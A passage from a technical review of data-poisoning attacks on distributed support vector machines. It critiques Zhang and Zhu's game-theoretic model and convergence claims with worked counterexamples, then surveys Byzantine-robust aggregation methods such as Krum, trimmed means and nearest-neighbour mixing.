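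The damage also depends on the number of corrupted nodes, Vₐ. Consensus forces all nodes to the same w, so with equal budgets B and no cost the penalties add up to Vₐ²Cₗ√B‖w‖. Corrupting two nodes instead of one quadruples this total. Much of that growth comes from the unusual weight Vₐ on the corrupted nodes' losses. With the weight V that Forero and colleagues give every node, the total would be VₐV·Cₗ√B‖w‖, which doubles when the number of corrupted nodes doubles. In a network of six nodes with one corrupted, this total would be six times as large as the total with weight Vₐ.

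The minimisation does not involve the links between nodes, so as long as the graph is connected, neither its shape nor the position of the corrupted node affects the equilibrium weights of the simplified game. Yet Zhang and Zhu report that error rates at equilibrium vary with both. The variation must come from something the weights do not determine, or from iterations that stopped before reaching the equilibrium.

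The offset b may not be unique at equilibrium. Suppose a strong attack shrinks the weights so far that every example lies inside the margin, and the two classes are equally large. Raising b slightly then lowers the loss on each positive example by as much as it raises the loss on each negative one, so a range of offsets is optimal. Some may separate the classes well, while others put every example in one class. All these offsets give the same equilibrium payoff, but the error rate depends on which one the algorithm reaches.

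### The smallest example

An invented case with one example shows what the equilibrium protects against and at what price. Again x = 1 with label +1 and no offset, but now Cₗ = 1. The attacker can move x by at most D and incurs no cost. The learner chooses w to minimise the worst case of

½w² + max{0, 1 − w(1 − δ)}, with |δ| ≤ D.

For a positive w, the worst change is δ = D, which leaves the learner with an example at 1 − D. The best weight is then 1 − D, or zero if D is 1 or more. This case is separable, so the simplified game is not guaranteed to be right, but here it gives the same weight.

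With D = 0.5, the equilibrium weight is 0.5, and the loss under the worst attack is 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875. A learner who kept the clean-data weight of 1 would lose 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If no attack comes, the equilibrium weight has the higher loss, 0.625 compared with 0.5 for the clean-data weight.

With D = 2, the equilibrium weight is zero and the attacker uses only half its budget, moving the example to zero (δ = 1). No weight can then reduce the hinge loss below 1. If the attacker instead used its whole budget and moved the example to −1, the learner could fit it with w = −1 at a loss of only 0.5.

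This is the best attack on the training loss but not on the classifier. An attacker who moved first and wanted errors on new patients would go to −1, because a learner trained on that example gets w = −1 and misclassifies every clean copy of it. The attacker's choice of attack can thus reverse when its payoff doesn't match its stated aim.

Zhang and Zhu prove that K′ gives the same value whether the learner moves first, committing to the weights with the smallest worst-case payoff, or the attacker moves first, committing to its best attack. In the example with D = 2, that value is 1. If the learner commits to w = 0, its loss is 1 against every attack, and if the attacker commits to δ = 1, the learner's loss is at least 1. Zhang and Zhu use this equality to justify solving each side's problem separately, with the other side's choice held fixed.

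### One round of the algorithm

The learner's half is the distributed training method of Forero and colleagues, based on ADMM, with one extra term. Each node v holds parameters rᵥ = (wᵥ, bᵥ) and a running record αᵥ of its disagreements with its neighbours. In every round it looks for new parameters r = (w, b) that minimise

½‖w‖² + V·Cₗ × (hinge losses at v) + VₐCₗ w·δᵥ + 2αᵥ·r + η Σᵤ ‖r − ½(rᵥ + rᵤ)‖²,

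where the last sum runs over the neighbours u, and rᵥ and rᵤ are the parameters from the round before. The final term holds the node close to the midpoint between its own last position and each neighbour's. The constant η sets how strongly it does so, and a larger η means shorter steps. At a clean node δᵥ is zero.

A round has five steps.

1. Each attacked node computes the attacker's best response δᵥ to its current weights.
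2. Each node solves a quadratic programme for one multiplier λₙ per training example, between 0 and V·Cₗ. An example clear of the margin gets 0, and one that incurs a loss gets the maximum.
3. The node computes its new parameters directly from the multipliers.
4. It sends these parameters to its neighbours.
5. It adds η/2 times the sum of the differences rᵥ − rᵤ to αᵥ.

The formula in the third step is

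rᵥ = Uᵥ⁻¹ (Σₙ λₙyₙ(xₙ, 1) − fᵥ), with fᵥ = VₐCₗ(δᵥ, 0) + 2αᵥ − η Σᵤ (rᵥ + rᵤ).

Here Uᵥ is a diagonal matrix, so it is easy to invert. Its entries are 1 + 2ηdᵥ for the weights and 2ηdᵥ for the offset, where dᵥ is the number of neighbours. On the right-hand side, rᵥ and rᵤ are again the previous parameters.

If a node's parameters stay above its neighbours', αᵥ grows and pushes that node's parameters down in later rounds. If all nodes agree, αᵥ stops changing. Solving the quadratic programme is the slowest step. According to Zhang and Zhu, its running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the number of examples at a node makes a round roughly eight times as slow.

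The attacker's payoff is a sum with one term per corrupted node, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, without any communication. Zhang and Zhu call this a "Game of Games", in which a local learner plays against a local attacker at every node and the learners are linked by the messages they exchange.

### Whether the iterations reach the equilibrium

The convergence proof has two parts. In the first, Zhang and Zhu hold the attack fixed and follow a standard argument for ADMM. They define J, which measures how far the shared parameters and the disagreement records are from their final values. In every round, J falls by at least an amount that depends on how much neighbours still disagree and how far the shared parameters have just moved. Since J cannot be negative, the disagreements and movements must shrink to zero. The nodes therefore converge to the learner's best response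 to the fixed attack.

In the second part, Zhang and Zhu briefly argue that both sides converge to the equilibrium together because an equilibrium exists, the learner's iterations converge to a best response, and the attacker's problem is easy to solve exactly. This does not follow, because J measures the distance to a target that depends on the attack, and the attack changes every round. After a change, the nodes may be further from the new target than they were from the old one.

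Alternating best responses can fail to converge, as in the one-example game with D = 2. Its simplified payoff is ½w² + max{0, 1 − w} + wδ. When w is positive, the attacker plays δ = 2, and the learner's best response is w = −1. The attacker then switches to δ = −2, and the learner's best response is w = 2. The two sides repeat these moves forever, so w alternates between −1 and 2 and never reaches the equilibrium at w = 0.

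Zhang and Zhu's algorithm does not take such full steps, because the midpoint term holds each node near its last position. But damping is not enough to guarantee convergence. Suppose two linked nodes each hold the example x = 1, the attacker controls both, and Cₗ = 1, η = 2 and D = 2. If both nodes start at the same weight, they always agree and αᵥ stays at zero. The update for either node is then

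new w = (4w + λ − 2δ)/5, with λ between 0 and 2.

From w = 1 the attacker plays δ = 2, and the update gives (4 + 2 − 4)/5 = 0.4. From 0.4 it gives (1.6 + 2 − 4)/5 = −0.08. The weight is now negative, so the attacker switches to δ = −2. The learner's next update raises the weight to w = 1, where the example reaches the margin and λ = 1.32. The nodes therefore repeat 1, 0.4, −0.08 indefinitely and never reach the equilibrium at w = 0.

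The same cycle appears with an offset, starting from zero, if each node also holds the mirror-image example x = −1 with label −1, Cₗ is ½ and D is 4. A larger η shortens the steps and narrows the cycle but does not remove it. The attacker's best response jumps from 2 to −2 as the weight crosses zero, so even a weight just above zero moves in the next round to about −2/(1 + 2η). For the weight to settle at zero, the attacker would have to play exactly δ = 1 there, and nothing in a rule that picks any best response favors that value.

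The convergence claim is therefore false as stated, though the algorithm may still converge in many games. Convergence can fail where the best response jumps, which is where all the net gains in s reach zero. If the equilibrium weights leave the attacker a positive net gain, its best response changes gradually near the equilibrium, and damped steps are more likely to converge. A large budget tends to push the weights down until the attacker's net gain is close to zero, which is where the jump occurs.

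In their simulations, Zhang and Zhu treat the algorithm as converged when the average error rate over 40 rounds changes by less than 0.00001. This rule can miss a cycle, because one that repeats every two, four or five rounds leaves the 40-round average constant. The reported rate may then be an average over several classifiers, none of them the equilibrium. A better test is to check whether the weights and the attack themselves stop changing.

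### Iterations that do converge

Replacing the local problem's term for last round's attack, VₐCₗwᵥ·δᵥ, with the penalty √Bᵥ‖s‖ closes the gap. Each node then accounts for the attacker's reply to the weights the node is about to choose rather than its previous weights. Attackers no longer move between rounds, the local problems remain convex, and the first part of the proof covers the whole computation.

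On the two-node example, the penalty is 4|w|. From w = 1, the first step again gives 0.4. The second step stops at zero instead of overshooting to −0.08, because the penalty's slope changes sign with the weight, and the weight then stays at zero. The change makes the local problem slightly harder, because the penalty is not quadratic. Once the weights are known, finding the equilibrium attack still requires checking both players' best responses. At w = 0, every attack is a best response to the learner, but w = 0 is the learner's best response only when δ = 1.

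The other option is to keep both players and use a method designed for saddle points, such as extragradient. It takes a trial step for both players, measures the slopes of the payoff at the trial point, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with those slopes. Each player's real step therefore takes into account the other's trial step. Extragradient provably converges when the payoff is convex for one player and concave for the other, its slopes do not change abruptly, and the steps are short enough. The hinge loss has a kink where its slope changes abruptly, but introducing a bounded multiplier for each example, as the quadratic programme already does, removes the kink.

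In the one-example game with D = 2, extragradient steps of size ½ starting from w = 0.5 and δ = 0 reach about w = −0.01 and δ = 1.02 after ten rounds. These steps find both the learner's weight and the attacker's halfway move, which alternating best responses never do.

### A simulation of the attack, not a defence

Under attack, the learner's iterations in *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) differ from the ordinary ones only by the extra term VₐCₗδᵥ, as Zhang and Zhu point out. To run the update, a hospital would need to know δᵥ, which means knowing exactly how the attacker had changed its records. It would also need the original records, because the hinge losses in the formula are those of the clean data. With both, it could simply undo the attack. Zhang and Zhu describe the algorithm as secure and resilient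 and say that it lets nodes respond to an attacker in real time, but they also acknowledge that a learner may be unable to tell even which nodes are under attack.

When the algorithm converges, an analyst can use it to simulate an attack in advance, on clean data and with an assumed budget, and estimate the damage. The recovery that Zhang and Zhu observe is also simulated. When their attacker stops, δᵥ returns to zero, which restores the original data and lowers the error rate. In a real network, records that an attacker has overwritten remain overwritten after the attack ends.

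A learner could use the penalty on the weights in practice, since it requires only a guess at the attacker's budget. But the penalty makes sense only for changes made after the learner has seen the clean data, as when Xu and colleagues treat new examples as disturbed copies of the training examples. Data poisoning changes the examples before the learner sees them. In the one-example game with D = 0.5, the attacker moves the example from 1 to 0.5, and ordinary training on the moved example already gives the equilibrium weight of 0.5. Adding the penalty 0.5|w| would account for the same attack twice and reduce the weight to zero.

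## Using the equilibrium to predict damage

To predict the damage from an attack, an analyst varies one feature of the game, such as the attacker's budget, and keeps the rest fixed. For each value, the analyst computes the equilibrium and tests the resulting classifier on clean examples. The share it misclassifies is the equilibrium risk, and the predicted damage is that share minus the error rate without an attacker.

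The test on clean examples is necessary because the payoff is a training loss, which can rise substantially even when the classifier makes no more errors. In the earlier one-example game with Cₗ = 1, an attacker who can move the example by 0.5 raises the learner's loss from 0.5 to 0.875, but the classifier still labels every clean copy of the example correctly.

### Budget, cost and timing

Zhang and Zhu ran their 2018 experiments on three data sets. The first is artificial, with two classes of points scattered around (1, 1) and (3, 3), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The second, Spambase, describes spam and legitimate emails. The third contains handwritten 2s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Without an attacker, the networked support vector machine misclassifies about 8.5 per cent of the artificial points, 16 to 17 per cent of the emails and 14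 to 19 per cent of the digits, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

In the opening experiment, the attacker has a total budget of 7,500 and controls all three nodes of a fully connected network. Each node has 80 training points from the artificial data. Under attack, the line the network learns no longer separates the two classes. A single machine trained on the pooled data also fails under this attack, though its error rate is lower.

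Zhang and Zhu then varied the attacker's resources. The error rate rises with the attacker's budget, but at small budgets it stays close to the rate without an attacker, which they attribute to the small size of the changes. The error rate falls as the cost of altering data rises, because a higher cost makes more alterations unprofitable.

Corrupting more nodes also raises the error rate. Zhang and Zhu attribute this to the attacker gaining access to more training examples. In this test, though, the attacker has a full budget for each corrupted node, so its total resources grow as well.

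In a test in Zhang and Zhu's 2017 paper, an attacker has a fixed total budget of 2 × 10⁸ to use against a network trained on Spambase. It does more damage by dividing the budget equally between two well-connected nodes than by dividing it unequally or using it all on one node. Zhang and Zhu give no reason, but the penalty in the simplified game may explain the result. The penalty is proportional to the number of corrupted nodes times the sum of the square roots of their budgets, and for a given total, that sum is largest when the budgets are equal. In units of Cₗ‖w‖, the penalty is about 14,000 for one node and 2 × (10,000 + 10,000) = 40,000 for an equal division between two.

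To find the best plan in general, an attacker has to choose the nodes and their budgets while anticipating the equilibrium each choice produces. Zhang and Zhu formulate this problem but consider it hard to solve, and suggest that the attacker instead pick the nodes with the most neighbours.

With one of six nodes corrupted, the timing of an attack makes little difference to the error rate it eventually causes. The error rate rises quickly once the attack begins, levels off, and slowly returns to normal after the attack stops. The game does not model time, so its equilibrium cannot depend on when the attack starts. The recovery depends on the simulation restoring the original data.

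Zhang and Zhu do not explain why the damage comes faster than the recovery, but the update formula suggests a likely reason. With this test's budget of 10⁸, the attack can push the corrupted node's weights by about 900 in one round, while that node's 40 clean examples can push them back by less than 50.

### The shape of the network

To compare networks, Zhang and Zhu define a node's degree as its number of neighbours divided by the maximum possible. They repeated each of these tests 20 times with different samples. In the first set, the attacker controls every node and divides a fixed total budget equally among them, and every network trains on the same 180 examples. The entries are percentages of test examples misclassified under attack.

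| | One machine | Three nodes, all linked | Six nodes, all linked | Six nodes, two neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 41.74 | 42.15 | 43.59 | 44.20 |
| Digits | 44.32 | 45.26 | 46.34 | 46.85 |

On Spambase, the error rate is 37.09 per cent for one machine and 45.71 per cent for six fully linked nodes. Zhang and Zhu conclude that a network is more secure with fewer nodes and more links. These effects are small on the artificial data and the digits. On the artificial data, the attack adds more than 30 percentage points to the error rate, while the choice of network changes it by at most 2.5 points.

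They suggest that a corrupted node can recover by learning from healthy neighbours, which would favour well-connected networks. But this cannot explain the results in the table, where no node is healthy.

The advantage of fewer nodes may come from simplifying the game. In the simplified game, an attacker with a total budget of 100,000 on one machine can move examples by a combined distance of about 316. If the same budget is divided among six nodes, the attacker can move them by about 129 at each node, or 775 in total. In the original game, the combined distance is about 4,243 with either one node or six, because the attacker can spread its changes over all 180 examples.

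The second set of tests concerns the position of a single corrupted node. They use two networks, each with six nodes and five links. The unbalanced network is a star, with a central node linked to the other five, and the one Zhang and Zhu call balanced is a line.

| | Centre of star | Outer node of star | Inner node of line | End of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 43.43 | 35.45 | 36.00 | 28.12 |
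| Spambase | 43.44 | 39.87 | 41.65 | 36.62 |
| Digits | 46.72 | 41.91 | 43.41 | 33.48 |

On the artificial data, corrupting the node at the centre of the star network causes 15 points more error than corrupting a node at the end of the line network. Zhang and Zhu conclude that nodes with more neighbours are more dangerous when corrupted and that balanced networks are safer. In the introduction to their 2020 paper, they report the same pattern for the number of neighbours and add that even small noise on the parameters that nodes exchange can cause the system to fail.

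They do not explain why position matters. The argument about healthy neighbours implies the opposite effect, since the centre of the star has five of them. The speed at which false parameters spread is a more plausible cause. False parameters from the centre of the star reach every other node in one round, while those from one end of the line take five rounds to reach the other end.

The last test adds training examples to the corrupted node of a three-node network. Doubling its examples from 50 to 100 lowers the error rate under attack from 37.78 to 33.68 per cent on Spambase and from 36.06 to 31.50 per cent on the digits. The error rate without an attacker hardly changes on Spambase, but on the digits it also falls, from 18.50 to 15.67 per cent, so more than half of the improvement there is unrelated to security.

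More data at a node helps because the attacker's budget is fixed and has less effect on a larger dataset. Zhang and Zhu's 2017 paper instead attributes the benefit to a lower share of incorrect examples, which is not quite right for their game because the attacker may alter every example at the node.

### Whether the reported errors belong to an equilibrium

As noted earlier, the effect of position is hard to reconcile with the equilibrium of the simplified game. So is a result from the 2017 experiment with one corrupted node out of three, where the error rate is much higher at the corrupted node than at the other two. At an equilibrium, all the nodes share one classifier and each tests it on 1,000 points from the same source, so their error rates should differ only by chance.

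The first experiment in the 2018 paper provides a direct check on the equilibrium's prediction. The artificial data and the simplified game's penalty on the weights both look the same if the two measurements are swapped, so the equilibrium must give the measurements equal weight, as training on clean data does. The line therefore keeps its direction, and a similar symmetry between the classes keeps it midway between them. A rough calculation for the budget of 7,500 shows the weights shrinking to about a third of their clean length, but this does not move the line, so the error rate should stay near 8 per cent. Yet Zhang and Zhu show a line that fails to separate the classes.

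At larger budgets, the equilibrium barely narrows down the error rate on the artificial data. In the tests on the star and the line, the attacker has a budget of 10⁸ and a cost of 0.01, so the equilibrium weight on each measurement is about 0.01. If the classes are the same size, every offset b between about −1 and 0.9 then gives the same payoff. Only offsets close to −0.04 separate the classes well, and most of the others put nearly every point in one class. The equilibrium is therefore consistent with any error rate from 8 to 50 per cent.

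The most likely explanation is that the iterations had not settled, as in the cycles described in the previous section. At this budget, a single round can change the weights of a corrupted node at the end of the line by more than 3,000, so the algorithm is unlikely to settle at 0.01. If so, the published rates describe how this algorithm behaves while an attacker keeps adjusting to it. They may still rank networks correctly under those conditions, but they are not reliable estimates of equilibrium risk. The symmetry argument does not extend to Spambase or the digits, where the equilibrium itself may predict real damage because shrinking the weights can also turn the dividing line.

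### How large the attacks are

The budgets in these experiments are far too large to serve their purpose, which was to keep attacks unnoticed. In the 2017 test, the attacker has a budget of 9,000,000 at a node with 80 points. If it spreads this evenly, it can move every point by √(9,000,000/80), or about 335 units, when the centres of the two classes are only 2.8 units apart. Almost any check on the range of the data would catch such points.

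The budget of 7,500 over 240 points is much smaller, but it still allows each point to shift by about 5.6 units. A typical point from the class around (1, 1) could move past the other class to about (5, 5), where few points of either class lie.

The budgets for the real data are even harder to defend. In the tests on the star and the line, the attacker can move each of the 40 digit images at the corrupted node by about 1,580 units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two 784-pixel images can be at most 28 units apart, so examples moved that far are no longer valid images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the shift averages 56 grey levels per pixel. For Spambase, the shift is about 1.6 million units per email, although most of the dataset's features are percentages.

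An attacker who must stay unnoticed might shift each point by no more than 1 unit, the standard deviation within a class. At a node with 80 points, this requires a budget of 80. Zhang and Zhu's tests provide little evidence about such hidden attacks. The error rate stays near normal in their tests with small budgets, but the simplified game understates these attacks because it converts a budget of 80 into a combined shift of only √80, or about 9 units, when the attacker could achieve 80. The attacks in their tests with large budgets would be visible.

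### When every node is a player

In Zhang and Zhu's game, one player, the learner, trains at all the nodes. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) makes each node a player with its own interests. Each node chooses between two conventions, x and y, such as two technical standards, rather than training on data. If two neighbours both choose x, each receives 1 + α. If both choose y, each receives 1, and if they disagree, neither receives anything. The best outcome is for everyone to choose x.

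The nodes follow a rule called log-linear learning. At each step, one randomly chosen node reconsiders its choice while the others keep theirs. If U is the benefit of an option given the neighbours' current choices, the node picks that option with a probability proportional to e^(βU). The constant β sets how closely the node follows its own benefit. Suppose α = 0.5 and a node has one neighbour on each convention, so that x is worth 1.5 and y is worth 1. With β = 2 the node picks x about 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 10 more than 99 per cent. Occasional inferior choices let the network leave a poor arrangement, such as one where every node uses y. As β grows without limit, the network spends almost all its time in the arrangement with the highest total benefit.

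In this model, the attacker attaches a false neighbour to at most a share γ of the nodes and chooses which convention each false neighbour displays. In the example above, a false neighbour displaying y raises the value of y from 1 to 2, so the node now prefers y. Paarporn and colleagues measure the damage by the network's efficiency, which is the total benefit in the worst arrangement that can persist, divided by the best possible total. The attacker knows the nodes' rule when it chooses its plan, so the model resembles a Stackelberg game in which the nodes commit first.

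Paarporn and colleagues study rings in which each node has links to the k nearest nodes on either side. The ring with the fewest links, k = 1, is the most vulnerable. An attacker who does not know the network can do no damage if α is at least 1/k, even with a false neighbour at every node. When α = 0.5, two neighbours on each side are enough. More links protect the ring because a false neighbour has less influence on a node with many real ones. This result is a theorem, and it agrees with Zhang and Zhu's finding that more links make a network safer.

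They then compare two advantages an attacker might have. A dynamic attacker can move its false neighbours and change what they display as the nodes change their choices, while a static one must leave them as they are. An informed attacker knows the structure of the network and can choose which nodes to target. For a very large ring with k = 1 and α = 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Attacker | Efficiency of the network |
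|---|---|
| Static, uninformed | 100% while γ is below 1/2, then falling to 67% at γ = 1 |
| Dynamic, uninformed | 67% for any γ above zero |
| Static, informed | Falls to 52%, but only once γ reaches 6/7 |
| Dynamic, informed | Falls to 52% once γ reaches 2/7 |

A weak attacker can do as much damage as a stronger one if it can move its false neighbours. A false neighbour can switch one node to y and then move to the next, so even a few can eventually convert the whole ring. Every link is then worth 1 instead of 1.5, which gives the 67 per cent.

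An attacker who knows the network and has enough false neighbours can cause a worse outcome by maintaining a pattern of two nodes on x followed by five on y, repeated around the ring. Links between the two groups are worth nothing because the nodes they join disagree, so efficiency falls to 52 per cent, lower than if every node used y.

Whether a dynamic attacker without information does more damage than an informed static one depends on γ, the fraction of nodes the attacker can influence. Paarporn and colleagues prove that the dynamic attacker does more damage when γ is below α, the static attacker does more when γ is above α, and the two do equal damage when γ = α. With α = 0.2, for example, the static attacker does more damage when attackers can influence more than a fifth of the nodes.

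These comparisons hold for very large rings with k = 1, and the "uninformed" dynamic attacker can still see the nodes' current choices. The results do not carry over directly to a network that trains a classifier, but they point to a limitation of Zhang and Zhu's experiments, where the attacker always knows the whole system and holds the same nodes throughout an attack. An attacker who can corrupt only a few hospitals at a time, but can switch between them during training, may do more harm than those experiments would predict.

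## Choosing a fixed defence for the network

The learner sets up a fixed defence before training and does not change it, unlike the defences discussed later, which adapt during training. Depending on what the learner controls, a fixed defence may alter the links between nodes, the amount of data, or how each node treats the messages it receives. Zhang and Zhu propose and test four such defences in their 2017 paper. Research on Byzantine nodes goes further by replacing the averaging step.

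### Changing the links or the data

Zhang and Zhu advise the learner to use a network with few nodes, many links and equal numbers of neighbours. They base this on experiments with four networks, dividing 240 artificial training examples among the nodes of each. Network A has three nodes and the others have six. All the nodes are linked to each other in A and B, each node in C has two neighbours, and D has as many links as C but spread unevenly. The attacker controls one node in A and two in each of the others, so it can always alter 80 examples. Error rates were lower in A and B than in C and D.

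The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger networks. The attacker has a budget of 500,000 for each node it holds, so its total budget is twice as large against B, C and D as against A. In the simplified game, this also doubles the attack penalty relative to the rest of the training problem. The comparison of B with C is fairer, and it supports adding links.

Using fewer nodes slows every round considerably, because each node has to train on more examples. Many networks also have fixed links. Zhang and Zhu recommend this defence for networks whose nodes can easily change which others they communicate with, such as wireless temperature sensors in a building.

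They also write the choice of network as an optimisation problem, which they consider hard to solve. The learner chooses the nodes, the links and the number of examples at each node, given the costs of training and communication. But the formula subtracts these costs from the quantity the learner minimises, so it favours networks with higher costs. Adding the costs instead is not enough, because the payoff sums the losses over all the training examples, and a network with no data has no losses. A usable version would minimise the sum of the costs and the predicted error on clean test examples.

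If the links are fixed, the learner can add training examples instead. Zhang and Zhu tested this on network C, with a budget of 1,000,000 at one corrupted node. They added examples either from the start or after 50 rounds, and the error rate fell further as they added more. Adding examples to the corrupted node helped more than adding them to clean nodes.

That last finding is hard to use, since the learner may not know which node is corrupted. It also does not follow from the equilibrium. In the simplified game, a new example has the same effect wherever the learner stores it. In the original game, a new example should help less at the corrupted node, because the attacker can spread its budget over more examples there. The finding probably arises because extra clean examples at the corrupted node push its weights back harder in each round of the simulation. A learner who does not know where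 the attack is can add examples everywhere, but this takes more computing time and memory. An attacker with full control of a hospital's database could also alter the new records.

### Ignoring neighbours and refusing updates

Verification filters the parameters that nodes exchange, without changing the links or the data. After each exchange, a node compares its neighbours' parameters with its own, and in the next round it uses only those within a tolerance τ of its own. Zhang and Zhu reason that consensus keeps all the nodes' parameters close together, so a large difference is a sign of an attack.

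The first test used τ = 0.1 on four nodes, one of them corrupted, with 60 artificial examples per node. The overall error rate fell. The error rate at a clean node was close to the rate without an attacker, but at the corrupted node it was higher than with no defence. The corrupted node compares its neighbours' parameters with its own, which are wrong, so it ignores the healthy neighbours that could correct it.

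The error rate depends strongly on the tolerance τ. On Spambase, a tolerance of 10 let some of the false information through and led to more errors than a tolerance of 0.1. A tolerance of 0.001 was worse than no defence, and it kept the network from reaching its normal error rate even without an attacker. The nodes start from random parameters and hold different examples, so early in training their parameters are unlikely to be within 0.001 of each other. Each node then ignores its neighbours and learns only from its own 60 emails.

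Zhang and Zhu tested verification only against corrupted data. A Byzantine node that knows the tolerance τ could always report parameters just within it. Its neighbour would never ignore it, and these small differences would accumulate in the neighbour's disagreement record αᵥ each round. Because the multipliers are bounded, the pull of the honest data is also bounded, and the accumulated differences would eventually outweigh it.

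Verification is best suited to large networks where an attacker can reach only a few nodes. The corrupted nodes tend to have high error rates, so the learner can identify them later and repair or remove them without retraining the whole network.

Rejection is a test of a node's own updates. Each node v computes a residual that measures how much has changed since the last round,

Jᵥ = η Σᵤ ‖change in the midpoint between v and u‖² + (2/η) ‖change in αᵥ‖²,

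where the sum runs over its neighbours u. A known property of ADMM is that, without an attacker, the total of these residuals over all nodes never increases. Computing the total would take a central server, so each node checks only its own residual and refuses any update that makes Jᵥ grow by more than a factor ρ.

Zhang and Zhu tried three values of ρ on Spambase, again with one of four nodes corrupted. Both ρ = 1 and ρ = 1.5 lowered the error rate under attack, but ρ = 1 made training without an attacker take longer, while ρ = 1.5 did not affect it. With ρ = 100, the error rate under attack was higher than with no defence.

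They claim that honest updates always pass the test when ρ is greater than 1, but their proof only shows that honest updates can't fail it in every round. Suppose the residuals total 10 and ρ = 1.5. Six failures in a row would raise one node's residual from 1 to more than 11, which is above the total. But if that residual rises once, from 1 to 2, while the others fall by 1 altogether, the total has not increased and the node still refuses an honest update. The learner therefore has to find a suitable ρ by experiment.

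Rejection can also miss data that the attacker corrupted before training. The total residual never increases on a fixed data set, clean or corrupted, so this corruption may not cause a jump. In the simulations, the attacker alters its corruption of the data in every round, which can increase the residual. Rejection is therefore useful mainly against attacks that begin or change during training.

### Replacing the average

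Byzantine nodes can send false parameters or updates regardless of their data. The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of false values cannot move far. Suppose five nodes report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −50, and the last report is false. The average of the four honest reports is 1.05.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all the reports | −9.16 |
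| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value of each parameter separately | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | 1.0 |
| Krum | Picks the report closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 or 1.1 |

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. If f of the n nodes may be Byzantine, Krum adds up the squared distances from each report to its n − f − 2 nearest reports and returns the report with the smallest sum. In this example, 1.0 and 1.1 tie. The attacker can still move the median anywhere between 1.0 and 1.1, but not outside that range.

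All these rules need an honest majority. If three nodes report 1 and three report 5, the learner cannot tell from the reports which group is honest. Without an honest majority, the learner needs something else, such as clean data for testing the updates or payments that make attacks unprofitable.

Some rules fail even when well under half the nodes are attackers. Norm-based screening discards the longest updates and averages the rest. *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that it breaks down when a third of the nodes are Byzantine, although earlier work had put the limit at one half. Suppose two honest nodes report 1 and an attacker reports −0.99. Screening discards an honest report, and the other two average almost zero, so training stalls, whereas the median of all three reports would be 1.

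### When honest nodes have different data

An honest hospital with unusual patients may send an unusual update, which a server can easily mistake for an attack. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measure how well a rule copes with this. They call a rule robust with coefficient κ if, whichever n − f nodes are honest,

(distance from the rule's output to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (spread of the honest updates),

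where the spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average.

κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f), as a small example shows. A server receives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, and knows that at most one node is Byzantine. The four nodes that agree may be the honest ones. Their spread is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 1. But the attacker may be one of the nodes reporting 1. The honest reports are then 1, 1, 1 and 5, with an average of 2 and a spread of 3. The squared error is 1, so κ must be at least 1/3, which is f/(n − 2f) for five nodes and one attacker. No rule can avoid this error, because the server receives the same five numbers in both cases.

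The error carries over to the trained model. In the server arrangement, each update is usually a gradient, which lists how steeply the node's loss changes with each parameter. Training aims to bring the average honest gradient to zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the spread never exceeds G², then after T rounds the squared length of that gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T. More training shrinks only the second term. They also restate an earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/n)G².

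The median and Krum do not reach this lower bound when attackers are rare. If there are no attackers and six nodes report 0 while three report 3, the average is 1, but the median and Krum both return 0. This may help explain why plain averaging beat five robust rules in one of Peng and colleagues' tests, where each node held examples of a single digit.

Allouah and colleagues introduce nearest-neighbour mixing, which corrects much of this error. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With the reports 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −50, each honest report becomes 1.05 and the false one becomes −11.75. The median is then 1.05, the honest average. For the median, Krum and similar rules, mixing reduces κ to the order of f/n, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Some error is still unavoidable. With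 the reports 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, the median after mixing is still 1.

Later work relaxes the assumption that the spread has a fixed limit, which fails even in simple least-squares regression. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow a spread of up to G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average honest gradient. The honest nodes may then disagree more when they are far from a solution. The error that remains after long training is proportional to

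κG²/(1 − κB²),

and Ruan and colleagues prove that the algorithms they study cannot avoid it. With ten nodes, two of them Byzantine, the smallest possible κ is 1/3. The expression is then G²/3 if B² = 0 and G² if B² = 2, and it has no finite value at B² = 3.

An honest majority is therefore not always enough. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee for every problem of this kind unless f/n is at most 1/(B² + 2). This limit falls from one half when B² = 0 to one fifth when B² = 3.

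Nodes usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise also leaves a permanent error. Ruan and colleagues prove that local momentum removes this error. With local momentum, each node sends a running average of its recent gradients, so the noise cancels out over many rounds. Differences between the nodes' data persist from round to round, so the error they cause remains.

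Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, warn that momentum averages kept at the nodes drift apart when the nodes' data differ. They apply momentum at the server instead, after the robust rule, so devices that join only occasionally need not store anything between rounds. This speeds up training in most of their tests, but they acknowledge that the method is only as resilient as the rule it uses. Ruan and colleagues' result applies to local momentum on differing data and sets a limit on the harm that such drift can cause.

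Another refinement is to fix the length of each step. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) have the server use only the direction of the combined update, so a false report cannot make a step longer. They tested the method on handwritten digits, with 3 of 20 nodes Byzantine and each node holding only a few kinds of digit. It was more robust than momentum methods without fixed steps. In theory, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The part caused by differing data remains here too unless the honest nodes' gradients are alike.

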